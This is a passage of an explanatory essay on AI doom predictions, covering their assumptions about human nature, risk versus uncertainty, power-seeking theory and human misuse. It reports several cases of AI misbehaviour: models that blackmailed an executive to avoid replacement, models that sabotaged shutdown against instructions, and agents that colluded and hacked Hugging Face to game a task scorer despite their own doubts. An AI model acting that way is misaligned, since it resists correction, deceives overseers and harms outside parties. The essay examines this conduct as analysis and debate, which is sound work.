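# AI dystopian predictions: what they assume about human nature, and how the risks of an uncertain technology can be assessed

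## What AI dystopian predictions claim and what they assume about people

An AI dystopian prediction is a claim that artificial intelligence will probably or could plausibly lead to mass death, lasting oppression or loss of human control. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the idea from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which workers built on an assembly line rebel and wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the modern argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the term used in these debates for AI that far surpasses the most capable humans. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a starker version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

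Every AI dystopian prediction combines a claim about technology with a claim about how people, companies, governments or the AI systems themselves will behave. Nobody can yet examine a superintelligence, but people, companies and governments have long records, so much of the second claim can already be checked against evidence.

The argument reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans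 within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Critics, including the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, replied that such numbers are prophecy.

The claim changed as it was repeated, so anyone assessing it first has to establish what was predicted. Coxon's post gave a date, the end of the decade, but no probability, while Hubinger's gave a probability and a later date, around 2036. Later that month, The Irish Times reported a chance of more than 10% by 2030 and attributed it to a "whistleblower", but neither man's post contained that forecast.

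### Four premises in one prediction

A dystopian prediction has four premises. The capability premise is about what AI systems will be able to do. The behavioural premise is about how people, institutions or AI systems will act once that ability exists. The scale premise is about why those acts would lead to a catastrophe rather than a local disaster. The response premise is about whether anyone in society will stop the process in time.

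Coxon's warning contains material for all four, and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* describes the warning at length.

He expects superhuman systems that can hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He fears this could happen through a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He does not think present models are close to this, and told CNN that the worst they can do is perhaps to hack into something and do a lot of damage to infrastructure.

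He makes assumptions about how both the companies and their AI systems will behave. He says that Anthropic is racing because it believes no one else will act responsibly, and that OpenAI is racing too, with many staff who have not grasped how much is at stake. He also assumes that the systems will not reliably stay within the limits people set, citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems "entirely of their own accord". That incident is decent evidence that AI agents can overstep their task, but much weaker evidence that a more capable successor would kill anyone, because that claim also needs an argument about what such a system would be trying to achieve.

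The premise about scale has the least support. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* quotes Coxon as conceding that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". A standard defence of this vagueness is that people can no more foresee the methods of a superior mind than a dog can grasp nuclear war. The Free Press Journal reports this argument from an article by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who calls it the hardest scenario to argue against. It is also the hardest to support, because it includes no intermediate step that anyone could check.

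Coxon is gloomy but not fatalistic about society's response. He doubts that the industry is on track to stop a global race, and he has suggested a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. But he thinks "warning shots" such as the July break-in make agreements among American labs more thinkable. Reassuring predictions depend just as much on assumptions about how society will respond. A *New York Times* editorial replied to Coxon that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". Sasha Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, objects that the editorial skips the difficult part, which is how a society comes to recognise a danger as real and urgent enough to act on.

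Separating the premises also shows which ones an objection disputes. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Walsh replies that even a highly capable AI would run into planning permissions, lawsuits and public backlash. His reply disputes the premises about capability and society's response, but doesn't address whether such an AI would try to take over the Earth to make paperclips.

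### Five families of prediction

Most predictions fall into one of five families, or combine several. The table sorts them by the behaviour they require.

| Family | Typical story | Behavioural premise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine takeover | An AI system pursues a goal that has no place for people | Capable AI systems will seek power and resist correction |
| Deliberate mass harm | A person, group or state uses AI to make a pathogen or start a war | Some of those who gain the means want to kill on a huge scale, and will try |
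| Mass manipulation | AI-made falsehoods and tailored messages swamp public debate | Large numbers of people change their beliefs or actions when they meet enough skilful persuasion |
| Dependence and loss of control | People pass work, decisions and companionship to AI until they cannot take them back | People choose convenience, stop checking the results and let their own skills lapse |
| Reckless competition | Companies or states release systems they do not trust, because a rival is close | Competitors who fear losing skip precautions they would otherwise take |

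Sorting the predictions by weapon or death toll would be less useful, because nuclear war alone could belong to three of these families. An AI system might gain unauthorised access to the weapons, a government might use AI to destroy an adversary, or two rivals might each add AI to their chain of command for fear of being slower. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND researchers judged in a 2025 report that existing command-and-control safeguards currently rule out an AI-caused launch, but that this could change if AI enters the decision chain, which depends on what governments do.

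Predictions can also belong to more than one family. Coxon's combines reckless competition with machine takeover. The scenario Walsh finds most probable combines manipulation with dependence and involves no hostile machine. In it, job losses, misinformation, political polarisation and synthetic companionship slowly wear down a society's ability to sustain itself.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

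Social scientists commonly attribute disagreements about danger to differences in values and worldview. If those differences fully explained the disagreement about AI, testing assumptions about human behaviour would do little to resolve it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, looks for the exact points where the arguments diverge.

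The material was eight years of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme that has featured many leading AI researchers and executives. Large language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks, then broke the summary into conclusions and supporting premises. They labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did every step independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models also supplied premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unsaid. They found at least one such gap in 76% of the 1,943 conclusions.

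The next step was to pair each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one and check whether one person could hold both. If not, the models searched for the conflicting premises and marked as "roots" the conflicts that would remain even if the speakers settled every other point. Existential risk had 9,182 pairs, of which 82% were real disagreements.

Causal premises made up 40.1% of the root conflicts, compared with the 28.6% expected if conflicts followed the mix of premises in the arguments. Forecasts made up 25.7%, compared with an expected 10.7%. Conflicts over present facts were less common than expected (19.0% against 38.6%), as were conflicts over values (11.1% against 16.6%). The two sides mostly want the same thing and mostly agree about current AI, but they disagree about causes and about what will happen next.

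The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled permanently. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their disagreement to three questions: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures holds for a disaster that allows no second attempt. Across all the speakers, they find that optimists tend to see AI as an artefact that its makers design, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee.

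The study's sample, guests on one technology podcast, does not represent experts, let alone the public. Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but they checked them only against the summaries and did not review the later sorting of conflicts. The study also describes what people argue but does not assess whether they are right. The finding is still useful here because research can narrow a disagreement about causes in a way that it cannot narrow one about values.

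### What a human nature claim is

The five labels do not separate premises about machines from premises about people, and the latter appear where a reader might not expect them. LeCun's argument contains at least two, both labeled as facts in the analysis. He says that social species have a hardwired desire to dominate, which nobody has much incentive to build into AI. He also says that even states do not use biological weapons, because they could not easily protect their own populations and because international bans exist.

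A behavioural premise becomes a claim about human nature when it is supposed to hold for people across cultures and circumstances. For example, "This company will cut corners next year" is only a behavioural premise, while "People cut corners whenever a rival is close" is a claim about human nature. As LeCun's case shows, optimists rely on such claims too. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that predictions of machine takeover project human drives onto machines, though these predictions may seem to need no claims about human nature.

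Claims of this sort come in three strengths, and each calls for its own evidence.

The strongest assumption is that people have a universal drive, a motive that practically everyone has and that needs no special provocation. The desire to dominate that LeCun discusses is an example. Evidence for such a drive would have to come from many unconnected societies, and preferably from young children and related species too. A single well-documented society without the motive would seriously weaken the claim. Even if the drive exists, we could predict little about people's behavior from it, because people restrain most of their impulses most of the time.

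A more modest claim is that people tend to behave in a certain way, either on average or more often than not. The premise behind mass manipulation is a claim of this kind. Counterexamples do not refute a tendency, so the useful evidence is an effect measured in a large, varied sample and replicated by other researchers. The size of the effect matters more than whether it exists, because a persuasion effect can be real and still too small to change an election.

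The weakest claim, and often the most useful, describes how people respond to circumstances. Coxon told Axios that people under pressure to race have to cut corners, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. He added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety because of this pressure. He was therefore describing what pressure would do, and the right test is to compare similar organisations with and without it, or the same organisation before and after a rival catches up. LeCun's point about biological weapons also depends on circumstances, since one of his two reasons for restraint would be gone if a state found a way to protect its own population.

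The differences matter a great deal for policy. An agreement to slow down is close to hopeless if companies race because humans have a universal drive to win. But if each company races because it expects the others to cheat, a way to verify that the others have slowed down removes that reason. Speakers often move from the modest claim to the strong one without new evidence, usually with a phrase such as "that's just how people are".

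Dystopian predictions also differ in which people they make assumptions about. A prediction of deliberate mass harm depends on rare, extreme individuals, so evidence about the average person cannot settle it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million would release a deadly pathogen if it were easy. That would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, but a survey of 10,000 people would have only about a 1% chance of including even one of them. Its finding that the average person is harmless would still be correct. Records of actual attacks and attempts are far more informative about this risk. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge humanity at large by a handful of mass murderers. Predictions of manipulation and dependence do rest on what ordinary people do. Predictions of reckless competition rest on the behavior of a few hundred executives and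 officials, who have been selected for ambition over their careers and may resemble neither the average person nor the killer.

### Risk, uncertainty and two kinds of probability

In everyday speech a risk is any chance of harm, and the phrase "AI risk" uses the word in this sense. In the stricter sense, a risk is a situation in which the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known reasonably well. An insurer with a million drivers faces this kind of risk because it can estimate how many of them will crash next year, though it cannot predict which ones.

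Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are fairly clear, but there are no reliable probabilities for them. A firm launching the first product of its kind knows that buyers may want it or ignore it, but it has no past data for estimating the odds.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. LeCun and Yampolskiy are in this position. Before they could compare percentages, they would have to agree on whether failures are recoverable, which is a dispute about how the system works. Disagreement about how to value outcomes can also create deep uncertainty. In another pair that Koçak and colleagues examined, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not contest that companion chatbots reduce measured loneliness, but he questions whether relief from an artificial partner counts as the good in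 question.

An unconditional probability is the overall chance that something happens, allowing for the possibility that its preconditions never arise. A conditional probability is the chance that it happens if some precondition holds. For example, a given person is very unlikely to drown this year, but much more likely to drown if they have fallen off a ship at night.

Hubinger's 10% is an unconditional estimate. According to the Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. If all of his 10% comes from that scenario, a 50% chance of superintelligence arriving within the decade would imply a 20% chance of extinction given its arrival, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A 90% chance of arrival would imply about 11%. Two people can therefore both say "10%"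 when one is almost certain that superintelligence will arrive but thinks humanity would probably survive it, and the other doubts that it will arrive but expects it to be fatal if it does.

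## Do takeover fears project human drives onto machines?

Like every prediction of machine takeover, Hubinger's estimate depends on the premise that capable AI systems will seek power and resist correction. The best-known objection is that this premise describes people and is no evidence of how machines will behave.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argues that the goal must come from somewhere else. In his account, human goals came from natural selection, which is why some people have been megalomaniacs. He adds that technology prophets rarely imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

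In Scientific American's 2019 *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people tend to confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. But among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly live alone. Male elephants do fight for dominance, which LeCun and Zador take as a sign that the behaviour is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They also argue that AI systems never had to survive and reproduce, so they had no need for a survival instinct.

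The combined argument runs as follows:

1. Takeover predictions assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will want to dominate.
2. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them.
3. The human desire to dominate comes from natural selection.
4. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.
5. So there is no reason to expect an intelligent AI system to seek domination.

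The conclusion is too strong for the premises. They show that machines lack one cause of domination, but another cause could have the same effect. The first premise also misdescribes the main arguments for takeover, which do not need a machine that enjoys power. (Pinker has two further grounds for calm, that engineers will build in safeguards and that lone evildoers seldom succeed, but those are claims about people.)

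### Power as a means to other ends

Suppose an AI system has the goal of proving a difficult theorem. More computers, and the money to buy them, would help. If someone switched the system off, it couldn't finish the proof. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined such a system turning the whole planet, people included, into computing equipment.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out this reasoning in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. It is now called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the means usually proposed: staying in existence, gaining resources, improving one's own reasoning and protecting one's goals from change.

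None of this requires emotion, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject the attribution of human-like motives to AI as firmly as Pinker does. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dismisses the idea that overworked AIs would take revenge, because nothing guarantees that an intelligent machine has feelings of fairness or resentment. Its example of goal-directed behaviour without feeling is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and no desire to prove itself, but it kept finding winning moves. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect.

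Pinker's view that goals are separate from intelligence also implies that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including one that leaves no room for people. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, a clever machine need not be either ruthless or kind. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". That is reassuring only if developers can reliably set the goals they intend, which we can't learn by studying evolution or elephants.

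The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. It does not establish which combinations training will tend to produce, so it cannot by itself show that takeover is likely.

### A choice between one future and several

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized instrumental convergence mathematically. In a simplified version of their example, an agent makes a single decision. It can go left, where someone switches it off for good, or right, where it keeps running and then settles in one of two lasting states, A or B. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so each of the three end states (off, A and B) gets a value drawn at random between 0 and 1.

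Going left gives the agent one draw, which averages 1/2. Going right gives it the better of two draws. The chance that both fall below x is x², so the larger one averages ∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3. "Off" is the best end state only if its draw is the highest of the three, which happens one time in three. Going right is therefore better for two thirds of the possible goals, although none of them includes survival or power. With nine states on the right instead of two, the share would be nine tenths.

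The result does not depend on these particular random draws. If a goal ranks "off" highest, swapping the values of "off" and A gives a goal that ranks A highest and favours going right. Every goal that favours going left can be paired in this way with one that favours going right. The goals that rank B highest also favour going right, so more goals favour right than left.

Turner and colleagues prove general versions for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. They define a state's power as the average value an agent could achieve from it across many goals. In the example, the state on the right has a power of 2/3 and "off" has a power of 1/2. They show that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future does best to avoid being shut down, provided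 that it has several other places to settle. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore favour dodging the ghosts, even though most of those functions do not resemble the game's own scoring.

That does answer the charge of anthropomorphism, since the tendency comes from how the choices are laid out. But it applies to optimal agents, which always choose the best available action. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole situation. They expect their main conclusions to generalise but have not proved it. They also give a counterexample in which the path with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour. They do not claim to know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others.

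The assumption about goals is even more open to challenge. "Most goals" here means most of the ways of shuffling values among end states, with each counted equally, but developers do not choose goals at random. If they managed to train an agent to value "off" highly whenever a person presses the button, it would go left, regardless of how many other goals it might have had. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage bad power-seeking. That is an empirical claim about engineering, which their theorems cannot settle.

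Today's AI systems may not be agents with one stable goal. Developers train a language model to predict text, then reward it for answers and actions that score well. This training could produce one stable goal, several that conflict, or habits that look like a goal in some situations and disappear in others.

### From useful to pursued

In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. He concludes that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls these two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. It argues that the second does not follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal and are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one.

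Money helps with nearly everything a person might want, but most people never rob a bank, because they also care about staying out of prison and not frightening the staff. Anyone predicting an AI catastrophe must therefore show both that a system would find power useful and that it would care so little about the consequences that it would accept disempowering humanity to get it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory and reaches a more mixed conclusion. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a law degree gives more power to someone who wants to change the constitution, and a medical degree to someone who wants to cure a disease. Tarsney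 thinks this is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve either purpose.

If he is right, good behaviour by an assistant too weak to seize power is poor evidence of how a very strong successor would behave. The sceptic can fairly add that a theory is very hard to test if it makes clear predictions only about a situation nobody has observed.

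### Would a superior mind misunderstand us?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker raises a different objection. He writes that takeover stories require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He holds that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker means, so an AI told to maximise happiness would know better than to put everyone on a dopamine drip.

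Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thinking and aims. The superintelligence in the thought experiments has this kind of rationality, since it plans flawlessly but its understanding of human life never affects its goal. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Mitchell said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone.

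The standard reply is that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a capable system would know exactly what its operators meant but might not act on that knowledge, just as a con artist understands his victim's wishes without serving them. This answers Pinker's point about blunders, since a system could be dangerous without misunderstanding anything. It is a weaker answer to Mitchell, who doubts that knowing and caring can be separated so neatly in a mind that has learned about the world from people.

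Mitchell's objection is also hard to reconcile with Pinker's. Pinker's 2015 argument that a clever machine would have no built-in urge to dominate depends on goals being separate from intelligence, whereas Mitchell assumes they are connected, so that a clever machine would absorb some human decency. A sceptic can hold either view, but anyone who combines them must explain why a machine would pick up people's scruples but not their ambition.

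### Motives learned from human writing

A third possibility is that language models pick up human drives by imitation. They did not evolve, but they learned from text written by humans, who did. That text includes war memoirs, accounts of office feuds and many stories in which a machine fights back when threatened with disconnection. A model trained to continue such text might reproduce this behavior without any lasting interest in its own survival. In that case, a prediction based on human drives would not be pure projection.

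Imitation and instrumental convergence predict different behavior. If a system resists shutdown only because it needs to keep running to achieve a goal, it should stop resisting once shutdown no longer threatens that goal. If it is imitating familiar stories, its behavior should depend on how closely its situation resembles one, and it may resist even when survival serves no purpose.

Experiments from 2025 offer some support for each. That June, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, including Hubinger. They gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email assistant at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The blackmail stopped when the researchers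 removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. But the threat of replacement was sometimes enough even without a conflict over goals, which is hard to explain in purely instrumental terms.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly. They gave models a series of simple arithmetic problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted because the order to finish the problems conflicted with the order to accept the shutdown. When they told the models that the shutdown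 took priority, the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the models were pursuing the task rather than trying to preserve themselves. In later tests of newer models, Palisade still found some sabotage despite explicit instructions, at rates that varied with their wording and placement.

The main criticism of these experiments is that the prompts invited the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that they deliberately closed off gentler options and put details of the affair and the replacement so close together that a model might have treated the affair as a clue it was supposed to use. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared this line of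 research to the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which hopeful researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controls.

The criticism rules out using the 96% rate to estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail its employer. The rate describes how certain models, all since replaced by newer ones, behaved in one contrived story. But the results do refute the claim that AI systems, because they did not evolve, will never act to avoid shutdown. In explaining why machines would not need a survival instinct, LeCun and Zador did not allow for machines that would act as if they had one.

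### What seemed to move the agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident that Coxon cited was a real event, not part of a story written to tempt a model. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

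Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents that communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many of them had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

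The investigators had AI models read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each agent with one or more apparent reasons for joining. The models tagged 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as seeking to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these tags carefully, and a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behaviour.

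With those reservations, the findings fit instrumental convergence better than a will to dominate. The agents sought access because they expected it to help with a test score. They also showed little survival instinct. Some crashed or ended their own runs in risky experiments that gave the others useful information. An agent that already expects to fail its task has little to gain by continuing to run, and a few agents reasoned this way.

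Helping strangers to one's own detriment is harder to explain as a means to one's own goal. The behaviour might be imitation of human teamwork, or training might have rewarded cooperation. METR's work did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we cannot tell from the incident which explanation is right.

It does bear on the dispute about understanding. METR found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and that when they expressed ethical doubts, those doubts very rarely stopped them. These agents understood the limit and went past it, whereas Pinker's blundering AI would have misread its instructions. This is also a problem for anyone who expects understanding to lead to good conduct.

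Some commentators see nothing rogue in this behaviour. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that systems in this kind of test are built to get around restrictions and break into servers, and he blames OpenAI's sloppiness. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is fair if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than forming malicious goals. Hobbhahn's distinction fits the evidence better. OpenAI asked the agents to hack, but not to hack this target, and their reasoning suggests that many of them could tell the difference.

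### Is human frailty the real danger?

Newport's diagnosis is part of a wider argument that machine takeover needs little separate attention because the danger lies in people. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) supports this argument with recent events in which staff at OpenAI had switched off safeguards and managers elsewhere had apparently left systems to run unattended. It quotes Mitchell, who objects to describing the July incident as a story of scheming agents escaping their cages and blames the people who "failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

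Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They use "frailty" broadly, for limits of knowledge and attention as well as for vices such as recklessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as individuals. Their reconstruction, slightly shortened, is this:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties reduces the risk.
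3. So reducing the relevant frailties reduces the risk.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, takeover scenarios need few resources of their own.
6. So takeover scenarios need few resources of their own.

The fourth premise is easy to accept, since careless testing and weak regulation do harm whether or not anyone fears extinction. Swoboda and colleagues find the first harder to accept. They imagine researchers who work separately and sensibly, but whose results become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender of the premise can answer that combining them without enough thought is itself a frailty. But then every technological disaster would come from human frailty, because someone could always have chosen differently, and the premise would no longer help anyone decide what to do.

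They also question whether people can overcome their limits in time. Experts such as LeCun and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton disagree so widely about the risk that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. If human judgement is that unreliable, a plan that depends on improving it needs a backup, especially since a society that misjudges a superintelligent system may not get a second attempt.

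The fifth premise is the weakest. Even if human failings contribute to every AI disaster, people who want to correct them need to know which ones matter, and that depends on what the machines are likely to do. In the July incident, for example, OpenAI's faulty tasks, reduced safeguards and ineffective isolation were ordinary human failures. But a safety team that expected each agent to work alone on its assigned problem would have had little reason to prepare for hundreds of them working together against an outside company.

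## Would enough people want to use AI for mass destruction?

Predictions of deliberate mass harm assume that a small share of people would cause mass death if they could, and that an AI system would do what such a user wants. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was different because nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), the philosopher Emile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, complained that scholars had said little about who would use the most dangerous technologies. Torres compares two worlds. In world A, almost every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In world B, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. World B is clearly safer if we look only at the technology, but A is the better place to live if everyone there is peaceable and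 a few people in B are keen to use the weapon.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that some people want to cause mass destruction and that technology will eventually enable them to do it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

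Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics, but the method would have leaked or someone would have rediscovered it, and he expects many cities would have been destroyed.

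Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few actors, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

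Bostrom argues for the residual by saying that any randomly chosen person has a "small but appreciable" chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity. With billions of people, he says, it almost follows from the law of large numbers that some would do it.

We can't use the law of large numbers to work out how small the chance is, though. If it is one in a million, the illustrative figure used earlier, the world has about 8,000 such people. If it is one in 100 billion, the expected number is 0.08, so there is probably nobody. The argument depends on whether the chance is "appreciable", and judging that requires evidence about people.

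How many willing people it would take to destroy civilisation depends on the weapon. If anyone could build a bomb that destroys a city, civilisation would fall only if hundreds of people each used one, though none of them would need to want humanity dead. Bostrom contrasts this with a pathogen that would take five semi-skilled people a year to make but could kill billions after a single release, so one determined group would be enough.

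### Who has wanted to kill on this scale?

Torres sorted the possible culprits into types, which a forum post, *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, lists as superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres also distinguishes terror from error, since someone could cause a catastrophe without meaning to. The post proposes adding superpowers, and another post, *Who shapes global risk*, points out that very few groups usually have the power to influence such events. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, partly accepts this view and recommends combining the typology with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened. The premise is really about individuals and small groups, because a dangerous government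 is a single actor with an enormous budget, and the share of people with murderous wishes tells us little about it.

With eight billion people alive, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of individuals want to exterminate humanity. They take comfort from the difficulty of doing it alone. A team would find it much easier, but most of its members would have to share the motive. People sometimes join terrorist groups because of a relative, a lover or the thrill, and Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that such ties would bring many to accept the end of the world. That takes an ideology, and they find three plausible ones:

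- the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one;
- an extreme environmentalism that wants humanity gone for the sake of other species;
- strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all, which could make ending human life look like a kindness.

They know of no group that has explicitly adopted the third.

They name few groups, and several of these never acted on their words. The Gaia Liberation Front wrote a manifesto that called humankind a cancer. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button that killed millions. Saying this is much easier than spending years making the button, so declarations like his are poor evidence of how many people would seriously try. A radical environmental group called RISE did seek to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of the enlightened.

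Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, went much further. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament, Aum turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

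Aum shows that an organised, well-resourced group can have this motive. Its attacks were meant to provoke an apocalyptic war, but they fell far short of that. Kallenborn and Ackerman find the same gap between ambition and capability across the historical record, and judge terrorism extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. However, their record comes from a period when the means were hard to get, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would have acted if the means had been easy to get.

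### Malice and competence

Multiplying the share of people who are murderous by the share who are capable gives the share who are both only if the two traits are unrelated. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 8,000 people would kill on a huge scale and that one person in 1,000 has the skills to do it. If the traits are unrelated, eight people have both.

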